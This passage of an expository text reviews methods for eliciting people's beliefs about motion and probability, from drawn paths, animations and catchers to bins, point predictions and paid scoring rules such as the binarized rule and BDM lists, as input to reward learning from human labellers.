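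The information also has to be useful for a decision. A question that shows whether Ben expects 20 or 40 falls in 100 may provide a whole bit of information without changing which route is best for him. A designer can allow for this by grouping beliefs that lead to the same decision and calculating the information gain over the groups.

All these calculations assume that the person's real belief is on the list of candidates. If it is not, even carefully chosen scenes may only identify the least bad of several wrong explanations. Vafa and colleagues faced a similar risk when they looked for pairs of questions that would change people's minds. They collected most of their data in seven stages, and after each one they retrained BERT to predict which pairs would make people revise their estimates. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions and the rest from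 elsewhere. The informative pairs made the survey far more efficient, while the others could reveal changes of mind that BERT had not predicted. Because the collected pairs are not typical, the share that changed people's minds does not measure how often people generalize in ordinary use. A researcher who asks about balls and ledges can similarly mix in a few randomly chosen scenes and check whether any belief on the list predicts the answers to them.

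## Choosing the form of the question

A researcher who has chosen a belief and a scene still has to decide how people will answer. To find out what someone expects of a ball rolling off a ledge, the researcher could ask them to draw its path, click on the landing place, put a bucket there, pick the most natural of several animations, or give the chance that the ball lands beyond a line on the floor. The form of the question partly determines which belief the researcher finds, because people don't seem to take all of these answers from a single internal dynamics model. The same person can put a bucket in roughly the right place and then draw a path that no ball could follow.

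### Drawing a path

A drawing contains more information than a landing place. On the 1.25 m ledge, a person who believes in weak gravity and a person with the cartoon belief both expect the ball to land 1.25 m away, but the first would draw a path that starts to bend at the edge and the second would draw one that runs level for 25 cm first. The two paths are never more than 14 cm apart, which is about 1 cm on the page if the ledge is drawn 10 cm tall, so people have to draw with some care for the difference to show. A drawing also doesn't show when the ball reaches each point.

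Some of the best-known evidence that people hold wrong beliefs about motion comes from drawings. In *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curves and asked them to draw the path each ball would take once nothing forced it to curve. The correct answer is always a straight line. According to *Naive physics*, a news report in The Christian Science Monitor from the same year, 33% of the students drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a spiral tube, and 30% for a ball whirled on a string. In interviews, some said that the tube or string gives the ball a curving "momentum" that gradually wears off, much like the "impetus" of medieval physics. Students held this idea even though 32 of the 47 had taken at least one physics course.

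The percentages also show that answers to one drawing may not generalize to another. All three diagrams test the same law, but at least a fifth of the students must have curved the path for the spiral but not for the string, so they did not apply a single rule. Familiar objects also change the answers. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023), a review, describes an experiment in which people predicted the path of water from a curved hose better than the path of a ball from a curved tube, although the physics is the same. A researcher who wants to know what people expect of a delivery robot should therefore draw a delivery robot rather than a circle on a slope.

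### Choosing among animations

People who can't produce the right path may still recognize it. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, had people answer the curved tube problem by choosing among ready-made paths, shown either as still pictures or as moving displays. Adults chose the correct path more often when they saw the ball move. A curved path was the women's most frequent choice among the still pictures, and some women still chose one from the moving displays. Telling adults to imagine the event while they looked at the still pictures did not help.

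Mary Kaiser and Dennis Proffitt found something similar for other problems of this kind. People who had seen the animations judged their own wrong predictions unnatural. Proffitt and Kaiser (1991), in *Observer Properties for Understanding Dynamical Displays*, explain this with a pendulum whose cord breaks at the top of its swing. The ball is motionless at that instant, so it drops straight down, but people who get the problem wrong usually draw an arc. An animation shows the swing and then the fall, so viewers notice that something is wrong if a ball that has stopped suddenly moves sideways.

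A person who draws an arc and then rejects an animation of that arc has given two incompatible answers about the same event, which makes their belief hard to measure. Their response to the animation shows what they find acceptable when they see it, which may not be what they expected beforehand.

Animations also test only the options the researcher has prepared, so a poor set can make people look better informed than they are. Proffitt and Kaiser showed viewers a satellite that opened its solar panels while spinning in space. This should slow the spin, as when a twirling skater stretches out their arms. Viewers rejected the animations in which the satellite stopped or reversed. They accepted the one in which it slowed by the correct amount, but also those in which it slowed by the wrong amount, kept the same speed, or sped up. If the only alternative to the correct animation had been a satellite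 that reversed, the researchers would have concluded that people understood rotation well. A set of animations should therefore include the motion people would expect under each candidate belief, and people should be able to mark more than one as natural.

Proffitt and Kaiser conclude that animation helps when people need to follow only the movement of an object's centre of mass. When rotation and the distribution of mass also matter, people do badly even while watching the event.

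### Marking an end point or placing a catcher

Pointing to where an object will end up is easy enough for children to do. In *The development of beliefs about falling objects*, Kaiser, Proffitt and McCloskey (1985) had children predict where a ball would land after rolling off a table or dropping from a moving model train. The answer is a single distance, so it is easy to compare with a model's prediction, but it doesn't record the path, the timing or the person's confidence.

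People can give almost the same information through an action, by moving a catcher such as a bucket or paddle into position. But using an action can considerably change what they appear to believe. Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, had the same people draw a ball's path, catch the ball and release it.

In the study, 35 students watched a ball swing on a pendulum on a computer screen. In the catching task, a picture of a knife marked the point where the cord would break, and students slid a bucket to where they thought the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed still, and students clicked to cut the cord when they thought the ball would fall into it. The screen hid the falling ball, so students learned only whether it had gone in. In each task, students saw each of 48 scenes five times. Afterwards, on four paper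 diagrams of the pendulum, they drew the path they thought the ball would take if the cord were cut at the point shown. The researchers excluded three students who often seemed to respond at random, which left 32.

The researchers extended each drawn line to find where a bucket would have to be to catch a ball that followed it, so that they could compare the drawings with the other tasks. They then compared all the answers with a "noisy Newtonian" model, which represents someone who knows the laws of motion but is unsure of some details of the scene and cannot extrapolate exactly. Such a person makes predictable errors without having false beliefs about the laws.

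| | Catching | Releasing | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between people's average answers and the model's | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Correlation between people's average errors and the model's | 0.92 | 0.93 | −0.41 |
| Average correlation between one person's errors and other people's | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.29 |

The errors are more informative than the top row, because almost any theory will get the rough direction of the ball right from four very different release points. When people caught or released the ball, they missed in the same directions as someone who knew Newton's laws but was a little unsure of the scene. When they drew, their errors tended to go the other way and varied much more from person to person.

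The results for individual students were similar. The noisy Newtonian model described the catching and releasing of 24 of the 32 students better than any of four wrong rules, such as "the ball drops straight down" or "the ball flies outward along the line of the cord". But only seven students drew even roughly Newtonian paths, and only two drew all four correctly. None of the eight students whose catching and releasing best fitted a wrong rule drew the paths that rule implies. Students' drawings only weakly predicted where they put the bucket in matching scenes (average correlation 0.17). Four of a student's bucket positions predicted the fifth in the same scene much better (0.52).

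One possible reason for the gap is that students saw the pendulum swing in the computer tasks but not on paper. In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the ball's path on a screen, some after watching the pendulum swing and some after seeing only a still picture. Seeing the movement changed their ideas about how fast the ball was going when the cord broke, but did not make their curves more accurate. When the cord broke with the ball at the bottom of its swing, students who had seen it move were less likely to make the mistake of drawing it dropping straight down. When the cord broke with the ball at the top, where it does drop straight down, 6% of them drew the correct path, compared with 24% of those who saw the still picture.

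This seems to contradict Proffitt and Kaiser, who thought that movement helped with this same problem. The results probably differ because each possible answer in their study was a moving picture, so viewers also saw the ball move after the break. Seeing only the swing gives people more information about the situation, but they still have to produce the rest of the path themselves.

Smith and colleagues suggest that people reason differently in the two tasks. A small mistake in placing a bucket means missing the ball, so people run something like a simulation in their heads. A sketch seems to require less precision, so they reason in words that the ball is moving right and gravity pulls it down, so it goes down and to the right. Many of the lines on the sheets stopped well before the edge, as if students had only wanted to show the general direction.

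The rival explanation is that people use one internal model throughout and drawing is just a noisier way of reporting it. Smith and colleagues think this less likely, because people also make the typical drawing errors when they describe motion in words without having drawn anything. But their experiment can't rule it out, because each student made only four drawings, compared with 240 attempts at each of the other tasks, and always drew last. Smith and colleagues propose testing this directly by changing how precise people think their drawings need to be. A researcher could do this by telling people that the line must end where they would put a bucket.

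Using a catcher in the task does not guarantee that people will act on correct physics. Vicovaro describes an experiment in which people carried a ball while walking in a straight line and tried to drop it on a target on the floor. About half let go directly above the target and missed, because the ball kept moving forward as it fell. About half of people make the same mistake on paper. About half of those who watched videos and animations of an object released by a moving carrier also reported that it fell straight down, so even watching the event doesn't always correct the belief.

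For reward learning, the best form of question is the one that elicits the belief that guided the person's choices, which may not be the most accurate form. A labeller who watches clips of a robot tossing parcels into a bin and judges by eye whether each throw will go in is doing something close to the catching task. If researchers measured this labeller's beliefs with paper diagrams, they might find a misconception that had no effect on the preferences and wrongly correct for it. An engineer who rejects a written plan because "the parcel will keep curving" is reasoning in words, so a drawing or a verbal question may suit that case better.

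### Reading confidence from the size of a catcher

A fixed-size catcher shows a person's best guess but not how sure they are. Smith and Vul (2015), in *Prospective uncertainty*, tried to measure both at once by letting people change the catcher's size.

In one experiment, people watched a ball move across a table on a computer screen for half a second before a cover hid the rest of its path. Behind the cover, the ball travelled one of three distances and bounced off the walls zero, one or two times. People moved a paddle to where they expected the ball to arrive and used the mouse wheel to set the paddle's length between 0.78 and 7.8 cm. Catching the ball with a shorter paddle earned more points, so people had a reason to shrink it when they felt sure. The researchers took the centre of the paddle as the person's best guess and its length as a sign of their uncertainty. They analysed data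 from 43 students, who each attempted the same 450 trials.

Averaged over people, paddle length measured uncertainty fairly well. The average paddle was longer on trials where people's guesses varied more (correlation 0.45). The correlation was still 0.23 after the researchers controlled for distance and number of bounces, so people were responding to more than these obvious sources of difficulty. Average length also had a correlation of 0.45 with the uncertainty of a noisy Newtonian model, although the researchers had not fitted the model to paddle lengths.

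A single person's paddle lengths were much less informative. Their correlation with the scatter of everyone's guesses was positive for 32 of the 43 people but averaged only 0.10. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation in paddle length, while one of 0.10 accounts for 1%. The correlation is lower partly because one person's setting on one trial is much noisier than an average over 43 people. The scatter is also an imperfect measure of each person's uncertainty. If half the group is certain the ball will arrive at the top and the other half is certain it will arrive at the bottom, their guesses will be widely scattered even though nobody is uncertain.

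The largest differences were between people. One person's paddles averaged 1.9 cm and another's averaged 7.6 cm, close to the maximum. These habits were very stable: how far a person's paddles departed from the group average in one set of trials correlated at 0.998 with their departure in another set. But people who used short paddles were no better at predicting the ball. The correlation between a person's average paddle length and their average error was 0.04. Smith and Vul conclude that some people are more averse to risk.

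A little algebra shows why this prevents a researcher from reading length as uncertainty. Suppose a person's belief about where the ball will arrive is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and they make the paddle just long enough to feel sure of a catch to some chosen degree. The length is then

L = 2zσ

where z depends on how sure the person wants to be. It is 0.67 for someone content with a 50% chance of a catch and 1.64 for someone who wants 90%. If both have the same uncertainty, with σ = 1.5 cm, the bold person will choose a paddle of 2.0 cm and the cautious person one of 4.9 cm. Conversely, a 3 cm paddle means that σ is 2.2 cm if the person is bold and 0.9 cm if they are cautious.

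We can therefore use the length to estimate only the product of caution and uncertainty, not each one separately. The same problem arose with Ana and Ben, and another 450 trials would not solve it.

The points did not settle the matter either. If the reward for a catch was inversely proportional to the paddle's length, halving the length would double the reward but reduce the chance of a catch by less than half. The shortest paddle would then give the highest average score to anyone with a bell-shaped belief, however unsure they were. People who chose a longer paddle must have wanted something other than the highest average score, presumably to catch the ball.

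A researcher can partly solve the problem by comparing each person only with themselves. If someone's caution stays the same and they double the length of the paddle from one scene to another, σ has doubled. This does not work for people who already use the longest paddle in easy scenes, because they cannot lengthen it for harder ones. A better solution is to fix z by asking people to make the paddle just long enough to catch the ball nine times out of ten. People then have to understand what nine times out of ten means, so the task no longer depends only on perception and movement.

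### Probabilities, bins and several point predictions

Asking for a probability avoids translating a physical setting into a degree of confidence. Ben's "30 falls in 100 trips" can be used directly to calculate pc. But the person must be somewhat comfortable with numbers and must combine all the ways an event could happen into one figure. The answer also covers only whether the event occurs. Someone who gives a 30% chance that the ball will land beyond a line may expect that, if it does, it will land just past the line or on the other side of the room.

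When the outcome is a distance or a time, a researcher can divide the range into bins and ask for the probability of each. For the 5 m ledge, the bins might be under 1.5 m, 1.5 to 2 m, 2 to 3 m, and over 3 m. Bins can show that a person expects one of two very different outcomes, such as a ball bouncing left or right off a post. But they hide differences within a bin. The weak-gravity prediction of 2.50 m and the cartoon prediction of 2.25 m would both go into the 2 to 3 m bin.

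*Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions* (Eyting and Schmidt, 2020) proposes asking for several point predictions instead. The idea is based on how people give estimates in everyday life. A person who expects to finish a project in about 10 days may say 12 if being late is worse than being early, and 8 if being early is worse. The gap between the two estimates shows how unsure they are, even though they never stated a probability.

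Suppose that each unit of underestimation costs a and each unit of overestimation costs b. Let F be the probability, in the person's opinion, that the true value is below their guess. If they raise the guess by a tiny amount, they lose b with probability F and save a with probability 1 − F, per unit of the increase. The best guess is the one at which these balance:

bF = a(1 − F), so F = a / (a + b)

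When the penalty for overestimating is three times the penalty for underestimating, F is 1/4, so the best guess has a quarter of the person's probability below it. Equal penalties give the median, and tripling the penalty for underestimating instead gives the point with three quarters of the probability below it. If a person's three answers for the ledge are 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 m, they think the ball has a 50% chance of landing between 2.2 and 2.9 m. This assumes that people care about the stated penalties, which depends on how the researcher pays them.

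To test the method, Eyting and Schmidt randomly assigned 282 students to answer with three point predictions or with probabilities for four bins. The students predicted five unknown quantities, including the sum of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and the temperature in Frankfurt on a past day. They then received a weak or strong hint and answered again. Finally, they chose whether to pay a stated price for a payout equal to the unknown quantity.

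The students who gave point predictions finished their first set of answers 25% faster than those who used bins. On the last set they were only 11% faster, which could have been chance, and they had three numbers to enter while the others had four. They also reported feeling less insecure during the experiment. For reward learning, the most important measure is how well the stated beliefs matched the decision to buy. After a strong hint, point predictions agreed with that decision 5% to 20% more often than bins did, depending on the quantity. After a weak hint, neither method was consistently better. Buying a payout based on dice is very different from comparing robot behaviours, but it does test whether people act on the beliefs they report.

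Point predictions were less accurate for the number of dots. Eyting and Schmidt suspect that the bins gave people a clue, because the researchers had placed them across the range of possible values. They checked this in a second experiment, in which 45 new people saw 225 dots and answered with different sets of bins. Moving the boundaries up by 50 dots raised people's average estimate by 40. Making the bins half as wide reduced the spread of the reported beliefs by about 70%, though some of that may come from the calculation, which placed all of a bin's probability at its midpoint.

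A clue of this kind helps when the goal is a good forecast of the number of dots, but it makes people's beliefs harder to measure because the bins can lead someone with a misconception towards the correct answer. If a researcher centres the bins for the 5 m ledge on the correct landing place, people who think gravity is weaker than it is may move their answers towards that place.

Three point predictions can't show whether a belief has one peak or two. Someone who answers 1 m to the left, straight ahead and 1 m to the right may expect the ball to bounce off a post to one side or the other, or to land somewhere in a broad band around the middle. Asking what someone would predict "if underestimation is three times less costly than overestimation" avoids the word "probability", but the wording still takes some thought to understand.

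### Updating a guess as motion unfolds

All the methods so far take a single answer at one moment. Smith, Dechter and colleagues, in *Physical predictions over time* (2013), collected answers continuously. On each of 400 trials, 66 students watched a ball bounce around a table with walls on it until it hit a red or a green target. They held down one key while they expected the ball to hit red first and another while they expected green, and pressed neither when unsure. They earned points for time on the correct key and lost points for time on the wrong one.

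The researchers recorded people's key presses every tenth of a second. At each of those moments, a computer model simulated 500 slightly different futures for the ball. The proportion of simulated futures that reached a target predicted the proportion of people making a guess (a correlation of 0.84) and the proportion of those people who chose red (0.92). The model also explained 68% of the variation in people's scores between trials, compared with 32% for simple features of the scene, such as the number of bounces.

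A continuous record shows when an expectation forms and which event changes it. If many people switch from red to green just after a bounce, they had probably expected the ball to come off the wall at a different angle. But the record lags by the time people take to think and press a key, and the researchers had to estimate this delay when they fitted the model. As with the paddles, it is also hard to interpret when someone presses nothing. They may be undecided, or they may think red is 60% likely but be too cautious to hold the red key, even though holding it would gain points on average.

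People also don't always answer by imagining the motion. On five trials, the walls made it impossible for the ball to reach one of the targets. The model's prediction stayed uncertain for a long time because few of its simulated balls reached the other target. People became confident early, apparently because they saw from the layout that only one outcome was possible. A correct answer reached this way provides little evidence about the person's beliefs about speed and bouncing, so researchers who want to measure those beliefs should leave such scenes out.

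A guess can change even though the belief behind it stays the same. For example, a driver might believe that a coasting car will roll only half as far from any speed as it really will. At 10 metres per second, the driver expects the car to stop after about 100 metres. By the time it has slowed to 5 metres per second, it has already gone 100 metres, and the driver expects another 50. At 2.5 metres per second, it has gone 150 metres, and the driver expects another 25. The predicted stopping place has moved from 100 to 150 to 175 metres, although the driver's belief about coasting hasn't changed. A driver who had learned the true rate would switch to predicting 200 metres and stay there. A researcher who kept only the last answer would think that both drivers understood coasting quite well, so the early answers are the ones to use for measuring beliefs about dynamics.

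### Matching the form to the purpose

| Purpose | Suitable form | What it demands of people | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out what shape of path people expect, or how they would explain it | Drawing a path | Picturing the whole path and drawing it carefully | Timing, confidence, and beliefs that people use only when they act |
| Comparing many people or scenes cheaply | Clicking an end point | Working out one location | The path, timing and confidence |
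| Measuring the belief behind quick judgements of moving objects | Placing a catcher of fixed size | Acting on a prediction with a mouse or by hand | The path and confidence |
| Finding out which scenes people in general are unsure about | Placing a catcher of adjustable size, averaged over people | Turning a feeling of doubt into a length | Whether one person is unsure or merely cautious |
| Testing whether people notice that a motion is wrong | Choosing among animations | Recognizing a natural motion | What people expected before they saw the options |
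| Estimating the risk of a specific event, such as a fall | Giving a probability | Comfort with percentages or frequencies | Where, when and how the event happens |
| Detecting a belief with two or more separate peaks | Filling bins | Dividing 100% among the bins | Differences within a bin, and how far the bins suggested the answer |
| Measuring one person's uncertainty about a distance or time when their answers could fall anywhere | Giving several point predictions | Weighing the costs of guessing too high and too low | Whether the belief has one peak or several |
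| Finding the moment at which an expectation forms or changes | Updating a guess during the motion | Watching, deciding and responding at once | Reaction time, and whether a new guess comes from a new belief |

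## Paying people for their predictions

People who earn the same amount for any answer can save time by giving the first number that comes to mind. Economists therefore often pay people according to how accurate their predictions are. They hope the money will make people think before they answer, and encourage honesty from anyone with a reason to misstate their beliefs. For example, a labeller who likes the inland road for its view might exaggerate the danger of the cliff so that the robot learns to avoid it.

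Payment can also make predictions a worse measure of people's beliefs. People may misunderstand how the payment works, or give cautious answers to reduce their risk. They may also think harder than they did when they made their choices. Suppose a labeller compares two clips of a parcel-throwing robot in five seconds, then spends five minutes on the physics because a good prediction earns $10. The prediction will probably be more accurate, but it no longer measures the belief behind the labeller's choice.

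### What a wrong answer costs

A scoring rule is a formula that sets a person's payment from the belief they report and what then happens. The rule is "proper" if an honest report gives the highest average payment. The most widely used one is the quadratic scoring rule, which grew out of a method for grading forecasts that Glenn Brier published in 1950. With a $10 prize, a person who reports the probability q receives

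$10 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the event happens, and

$10 × [1 − q²] if it does not.

If the person really believes the probability is p, their average payment is

10 × {p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²]} = 10 × [1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²]

The report q appears only in the last term, which is the square of the difference between the report and the belief. The average payment is therefore highest when q = p. Ben, who thinks the robot has a 0.30 chance of falling off the cliff path, would face these payments:

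| Ben reports | Payment if the robot falls | Payment if it does not | Average, given Ben's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | $5.10 | $9.10 | $7.90 |
| 0.40 | $6.40 | $8.40 | $7.80 |
| 0.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |

Misreporting by 10 points costs a labeller $0.10 on average. One who wants the robot to avoid the cliff path can overstate the risk by 20 points for an average of $0.40. A different formula would not do much better. *A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele, 2014), a survey of ways to elicit beliefs, proves that any other proper rule with the same highest and lowest payments has weaker incentives than the quadratic rule around at least one belief.

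The incentive to find out more can be much larger than the incentive to report exactly. Suppose a labeller would give a throw a 0.50 chance of succeeding, but after replaying the clip would say either 0.20 or 0.80. An honest report of 0.50 earns $7.50 on average and an honest report of 0.20 or 0.80 earns $8.40, so the replay is worth 90 cents. All proper rules reward honest forecasts, but they differ in how much they reward finding out more. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) compares them using an expert who can pay to flip a coin again before forecasting, and shows that the number of flips worth paying for depends on the rule.

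The derivation assumed that Ben cares only about his average payment. Most people in experiments are risk-averse, which means that they will give up some money on average to make the amount more certain. A simple way to represent this is to suppose that the value of a payment is its square root, so that $4 is worth only twice as much as $1. Ben would then choose q to maximize

0.30 × √[1 − (1 − q)²] + 0.70 × √[1 − q²]

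The maximum is at about 0.35. By overstating the risk, Ben gives up a little money in the likely case that the robot stays on the path and gains more in the unlikely case that it falls. The distortion is proportionally larger for rare events. If Ana has the same attitude to risk and believes the probability is 0.05, she does best to report about 0.105, about twice her real belief.

Cutting the prize to 10 cents would change neither answer, because if people value money by its square root, the value of every payment shrinks by the same proportion. Real people may respond differently. Schlag and colleagues describe an experiment from Armantier and Treich's *Eliciting beliefs* (2013) in which the bias was smaller when the payments were lower. However, lower payments also give people less reason to think about their answers.

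### Paying with a chance of winning

Another solution is to keep the prize fixed and make the chance of winning it depend on the report. Under the binarized scoring rule, if Ben reports a probability q that the robot will fall, he wins $10 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it falls and 1 − q² if it does not. Suppose he believes the chance of a fall is 30%. Reporting 0.30 gives him a 51% chance of winning after a fall and a 91% chance otherwise, or 79% overall. Reporting 0.40 lowers the overall chance to 78%. Since the only possible payments are $10 and nothing, people should want the highest chance of winning whether they dislike risk or enjoy it, and they get that chance by reporting what they believe.

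Researchers can use this rule without showing participants any squared numbers. A computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. If the event happens, the participant wins if their reported probability is above the smaller number. If the event does not happen, they win if it is below the larger one.

The binarized rule still requires people to combine their own uncertainty about the robot with the odds in a lottery. A list of choices avoids this by asking for one comparison at a time:

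| Row | Bet on the event | Lottery with known odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 if the robot falls | $10 with a 1% chance |
| 2 | $10 if the robot falls | $10 with a 2% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 30 | $10 if the robot falls | $10 with a 30% chance |
| … | … | … |
| 100 | $10 if the robot falls | $10 with a 100% chance |

Ben prefers the bet in the early rows and switches to the lottery at about row 30. A computer then picks one row at random and gives him the option he chose there. If he pretended to switch at row 40, he would have only a 30% chance in ten rows where he could have had between 31% and 40%. In practice he can type 30 and let the computer fill in the rows. The list is a version of the BDM mechanism, named after Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak. Healy notes in *Explaining the BDM* that it works as long as people never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another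 one on offer.

The list has weaker incentives than the binarized rule. Ben's 10-point lie lowers his chance of winning a $10 prize by about half a percentage point, which costs him about 5 cents on average. If a researcher needs to know only which side of a threshold a belief falls on, a single row gives a much stronger incentive. For Ana and Ben, the threshold that decides the best route is 0.075, so a researcher could offer each of them a choice between $10 if the robot falls and a 7.5% chance of $10. Choosing the wrong option would cost Ben $2.25 on average and Ana 25 cents.

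Paying Ben for his original answer of 30 falls in 100 trips is harder. He has some belief about every possible count from 0 to 100, so the researcher would have to decide which feature of those beliefs to reward. Paul Healy's web page *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, which accompanies his December 2025 handbook chapter with Greg Leo, recommends asking for the probability of the event in one randomly chosen case. Here, the researcher would ask Ben for the chance that a randomly chosen robot trip ends in a fall, and pay him according to how that trip ends.

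### When people see the incentives

*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tested whether people respond to the binarized rule as the theory predicts. The rule was by then a standard method in experimental economics. To know what participants believed, the researchers told them the correct answer. In each of ten rounds, students saw a red urn and a blue urn and learned the chance that a computer would pick the red one, such as 2 in 10. They reported this chance with a slider and could win $8. In each round they also made two harder guesses after seeing balls drawn from the chosen urn.

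The researchers told everyone that an accurate guess gives the largest chance of winning. The groups, of about 60 students each, differed in how much they learned about the payments.

| What students learned about the payments | False reports when the chance was 50% | False reports at other chances | Reports that moved towards 50%, at other chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact chances of winning, updated as they moved the slider | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
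| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance of winning | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| A description of the random draws, without figures | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 23.8% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

When the true chance was not 50%, students who could see the figures gave false reports more than half the time, although they only had to repeat a number on the screen. The typical error was about 17 points. Another 60 students saw no figures at first but learned after each round what chance of winning they had earned. Their rate of false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

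Risk aversion should not matter under the binarized rule, and students' attitudes to risk did not predict who misreported. Several students said they stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer had picked. The arithmetic also makes it tempting to move toward 50% when an event is rare. If Ana moves her report from 0.05 to 0.15, her chance of winning after a fall rises from about 10% to 28%, while her chance otherwise drops only from 99.75% to 97.75%. Her overall chance of winning still falls, but only by one percentage point.

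Danz and colleagues tested whether the payments themselves caused the false reports by offering 162 people the same sets of odds as pairs of lottery tickets, without asking about their beliefs. When the first ticket had a 20% chance of counting, 51% chose a pair with more even odds than the best pair. Explaining the payments under the quadratic rule also raised the rate of false reports, from 26% to 39%.

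The pull towards the centre can also hide real differences between people. In a separate experiment, participants did sums and then reported the chance that they had come first in a group of four. Men reported a chance about 15 percentage points higher than equally successful women when neither had seen the figures, but the gap was only 4 points, and not statistically significant, among people who had seen them.

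Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a repeat of the main comparison, using questions about the UK National Lottery. Lehmann planned to recruit 140 people at a conference, but only eight took part, and the registration gives no results.

Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, found far fewer false reports. They compared the binarized rule, the list and a version with no details of the payment, and had people answer both alone and in pairs who had to agree on a number by text chat. When individuals were asked for the chance of drawing a red marble from a jar in which 12 of the 20 marbles were red, 97% answered correctly under the binarized rule, compared with 92% both with the list and without details. The chats showed that 8 of 61 pairs under the binarized rule at some point reported a number other than the belief they had stated to each other, compared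 with 3 of 61 with the list and none of 31 without details.

They then tried a rule that rewards lying. Under this rule, someone who reports a probability q wins with probability q if the event happens and 1 − q if it doesn't. A person who believes 60% therefore has a 52% chance of winning by reporting 60% and a 60% chance by reporting 100%. Of the people who answered the jar question alone, 90% still said 60%, and so did every pair. People seem to dislike misreporting, or to pay little attention to the incentives. Either way, honest reports under a proper scoring rule are weak evidence that the rule made people honest.

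Several differences might explain the conflict with Danz and colleagues. Healy and Kagel had people type a number. Danz and colleagues used a slider, which makes exact answers harder, and showed changing payment figures next to the question. Healy and Kagel recommend the list of choices, with the details in the instructions and not on the answer screen. Holt (2026), in *Belief elicitation and learning*, also prefers a list and calls binarization one of several "band-aid fixes" for the quadratic rule.

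### Does payment beat no payment?

Everybody in the comparison by Danz and colleagues could win the same prize, so it shows how much to explain about payment but not whether to pay by results at all. They cite three earlier studies, from 2010, 2011 and 2015, in which paid methods gave better answers than unpaid ones. Healy and Kagel list two other comparisons with the quadratic rule, one in which payment helped and one in which it made no difference. According to their summary, unpaid answers are noisier and are more often defaults such as 50%.

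The newest comparison, *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared the binarized rule, BDM and unpaid questions in an online experiment that controlled the information behind people's beliefs. Both paid methods took more time and effort. The binarized rule produced systematically larger errors than unpaid questions, and BDM also reduced accuracy, though by less. People who were good at reasoning about probabilities made smaller errors under BDM but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that published the paper, people who found BDM difficult often put in more effort and became more accurate, which did not happen under the binarized rule.

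Labellers often work online too, so this is the more relevant result for many reward-learning projects. But payment may have been unlikely to improve answers to the questions used. If people already have all the information they need, paying them can't make them look for more, and they can still misunderstand the payment rules. Payment could help more when people predict a robot's path from a video, because a careless person can skip most of the video.

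Averaging over many questions removes some of the noise in unpaid answers, but it does not correct a pull towards 50%. That pull makes a labeller with a strong misconception look merely unsure.

### Paying for a position or a distance

When people predict a quantity, such as how far a cart will roll, the way they are paid determines which summary of their belief they report. *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation* (Canen and Chakraborty, 2022) shows that slightly different incentives can lead people who want to earn the most to report the mean, the median or the mode (the single most likely value). If a belief is symmetric with one peak, these are all the same number. Otherwise the researcher has to know which one the payment rewards.

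Suppose a labeller thinks a cart will probably stop within a few metres, but has a small chance of reaching a slope and rolling much further:

| Distance | 1 m | 2 m | 3 m | 4 m | 5 m | 15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed probability | 10% | 35% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 10% |

If the labeller cares only about the average payment and has to guess a whole number of metres, these are the best guesses:

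| Payment | Best guess | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| $10 for a guess that is exactly right | 2 m | The mode |
| $10 for a guess within 1 m of the truth | 3 m | The centre of the most likely stretch of that width |
| $10 minus 50 cents for every metre of error | 3 m | The median |
| $10 minus 4 cents times the square of the error | 4 m | The mean |

Healy, summarizing his and Leo's advice, advises against asking people for the mean, because they have to calculate it and paying for it requires extra assumptions about how they value risk. He recommends asking for the most likely value (the mode) and paying a fixed sum for a correct guess, or for a guess within a set margin if there are many possible values. This is easy to explain, and people can't guarantee themselves some payment by choosing a middle answer. It also suits questions where people click where they think an object will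 land or position a bucket of fixed size to catch it, since the bucket's width sets the margin.

The model used to interpret the answers has to include the margin. In the example, widening the margin from nothing to 1 m moves the best guess from 2 m to 3 m, because guessing 3 m covers 70% of the labeller's belief and guessing 2 m covers only 65%. The best guess can also be somewhere the person doesn't expect the ball to go. Someone who thinks a ball will bounce off a post and land 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right should point to one side if the margin is 20 cm, but can point to the middle if the margin is 1 m.

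A researcher who wants the median can use another list. Each row offers a choice between a 50% chance of $10 and a bet that pays $10 if the distance is less than x, with x rising from row to row. The labeller in the example takes the 50% chance when x is 3 m, because they think there is only a 45% chance that the distance is less than 3 m. When x is 4 m, that chance is 65%, so they switch to the bet, which means the median must be 3 m. Replacing the 50% with 25% or 75% gives the other points that the previous section obtained with unequal penalties. Unlike the penalties, the list also works for risk-averse people.

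Researchers can also pay people for predicting a range. *A Method to Elicit Beliefs as Most Likely Intervals* (Schlag and van der Weele, 2015) describes a rule that pays people if their interval contains the outcome, and pays less for wider intervals. In one version, for distances between 0 and 20 m, an interval that contains the outcome pays $10 times 1 − (width / 20), and intervals wider than 10 m pay nothing. The labeller's best choice is 1 m to 5 m, which has a 90% chance of paying $8. Under this rule, a risk-neutral or risk-averse person will choose an interval they think is at least 50% likely to contain the outcome, whereas the points for the adjustable paddle favoured the shortest paddle however unsure people were.

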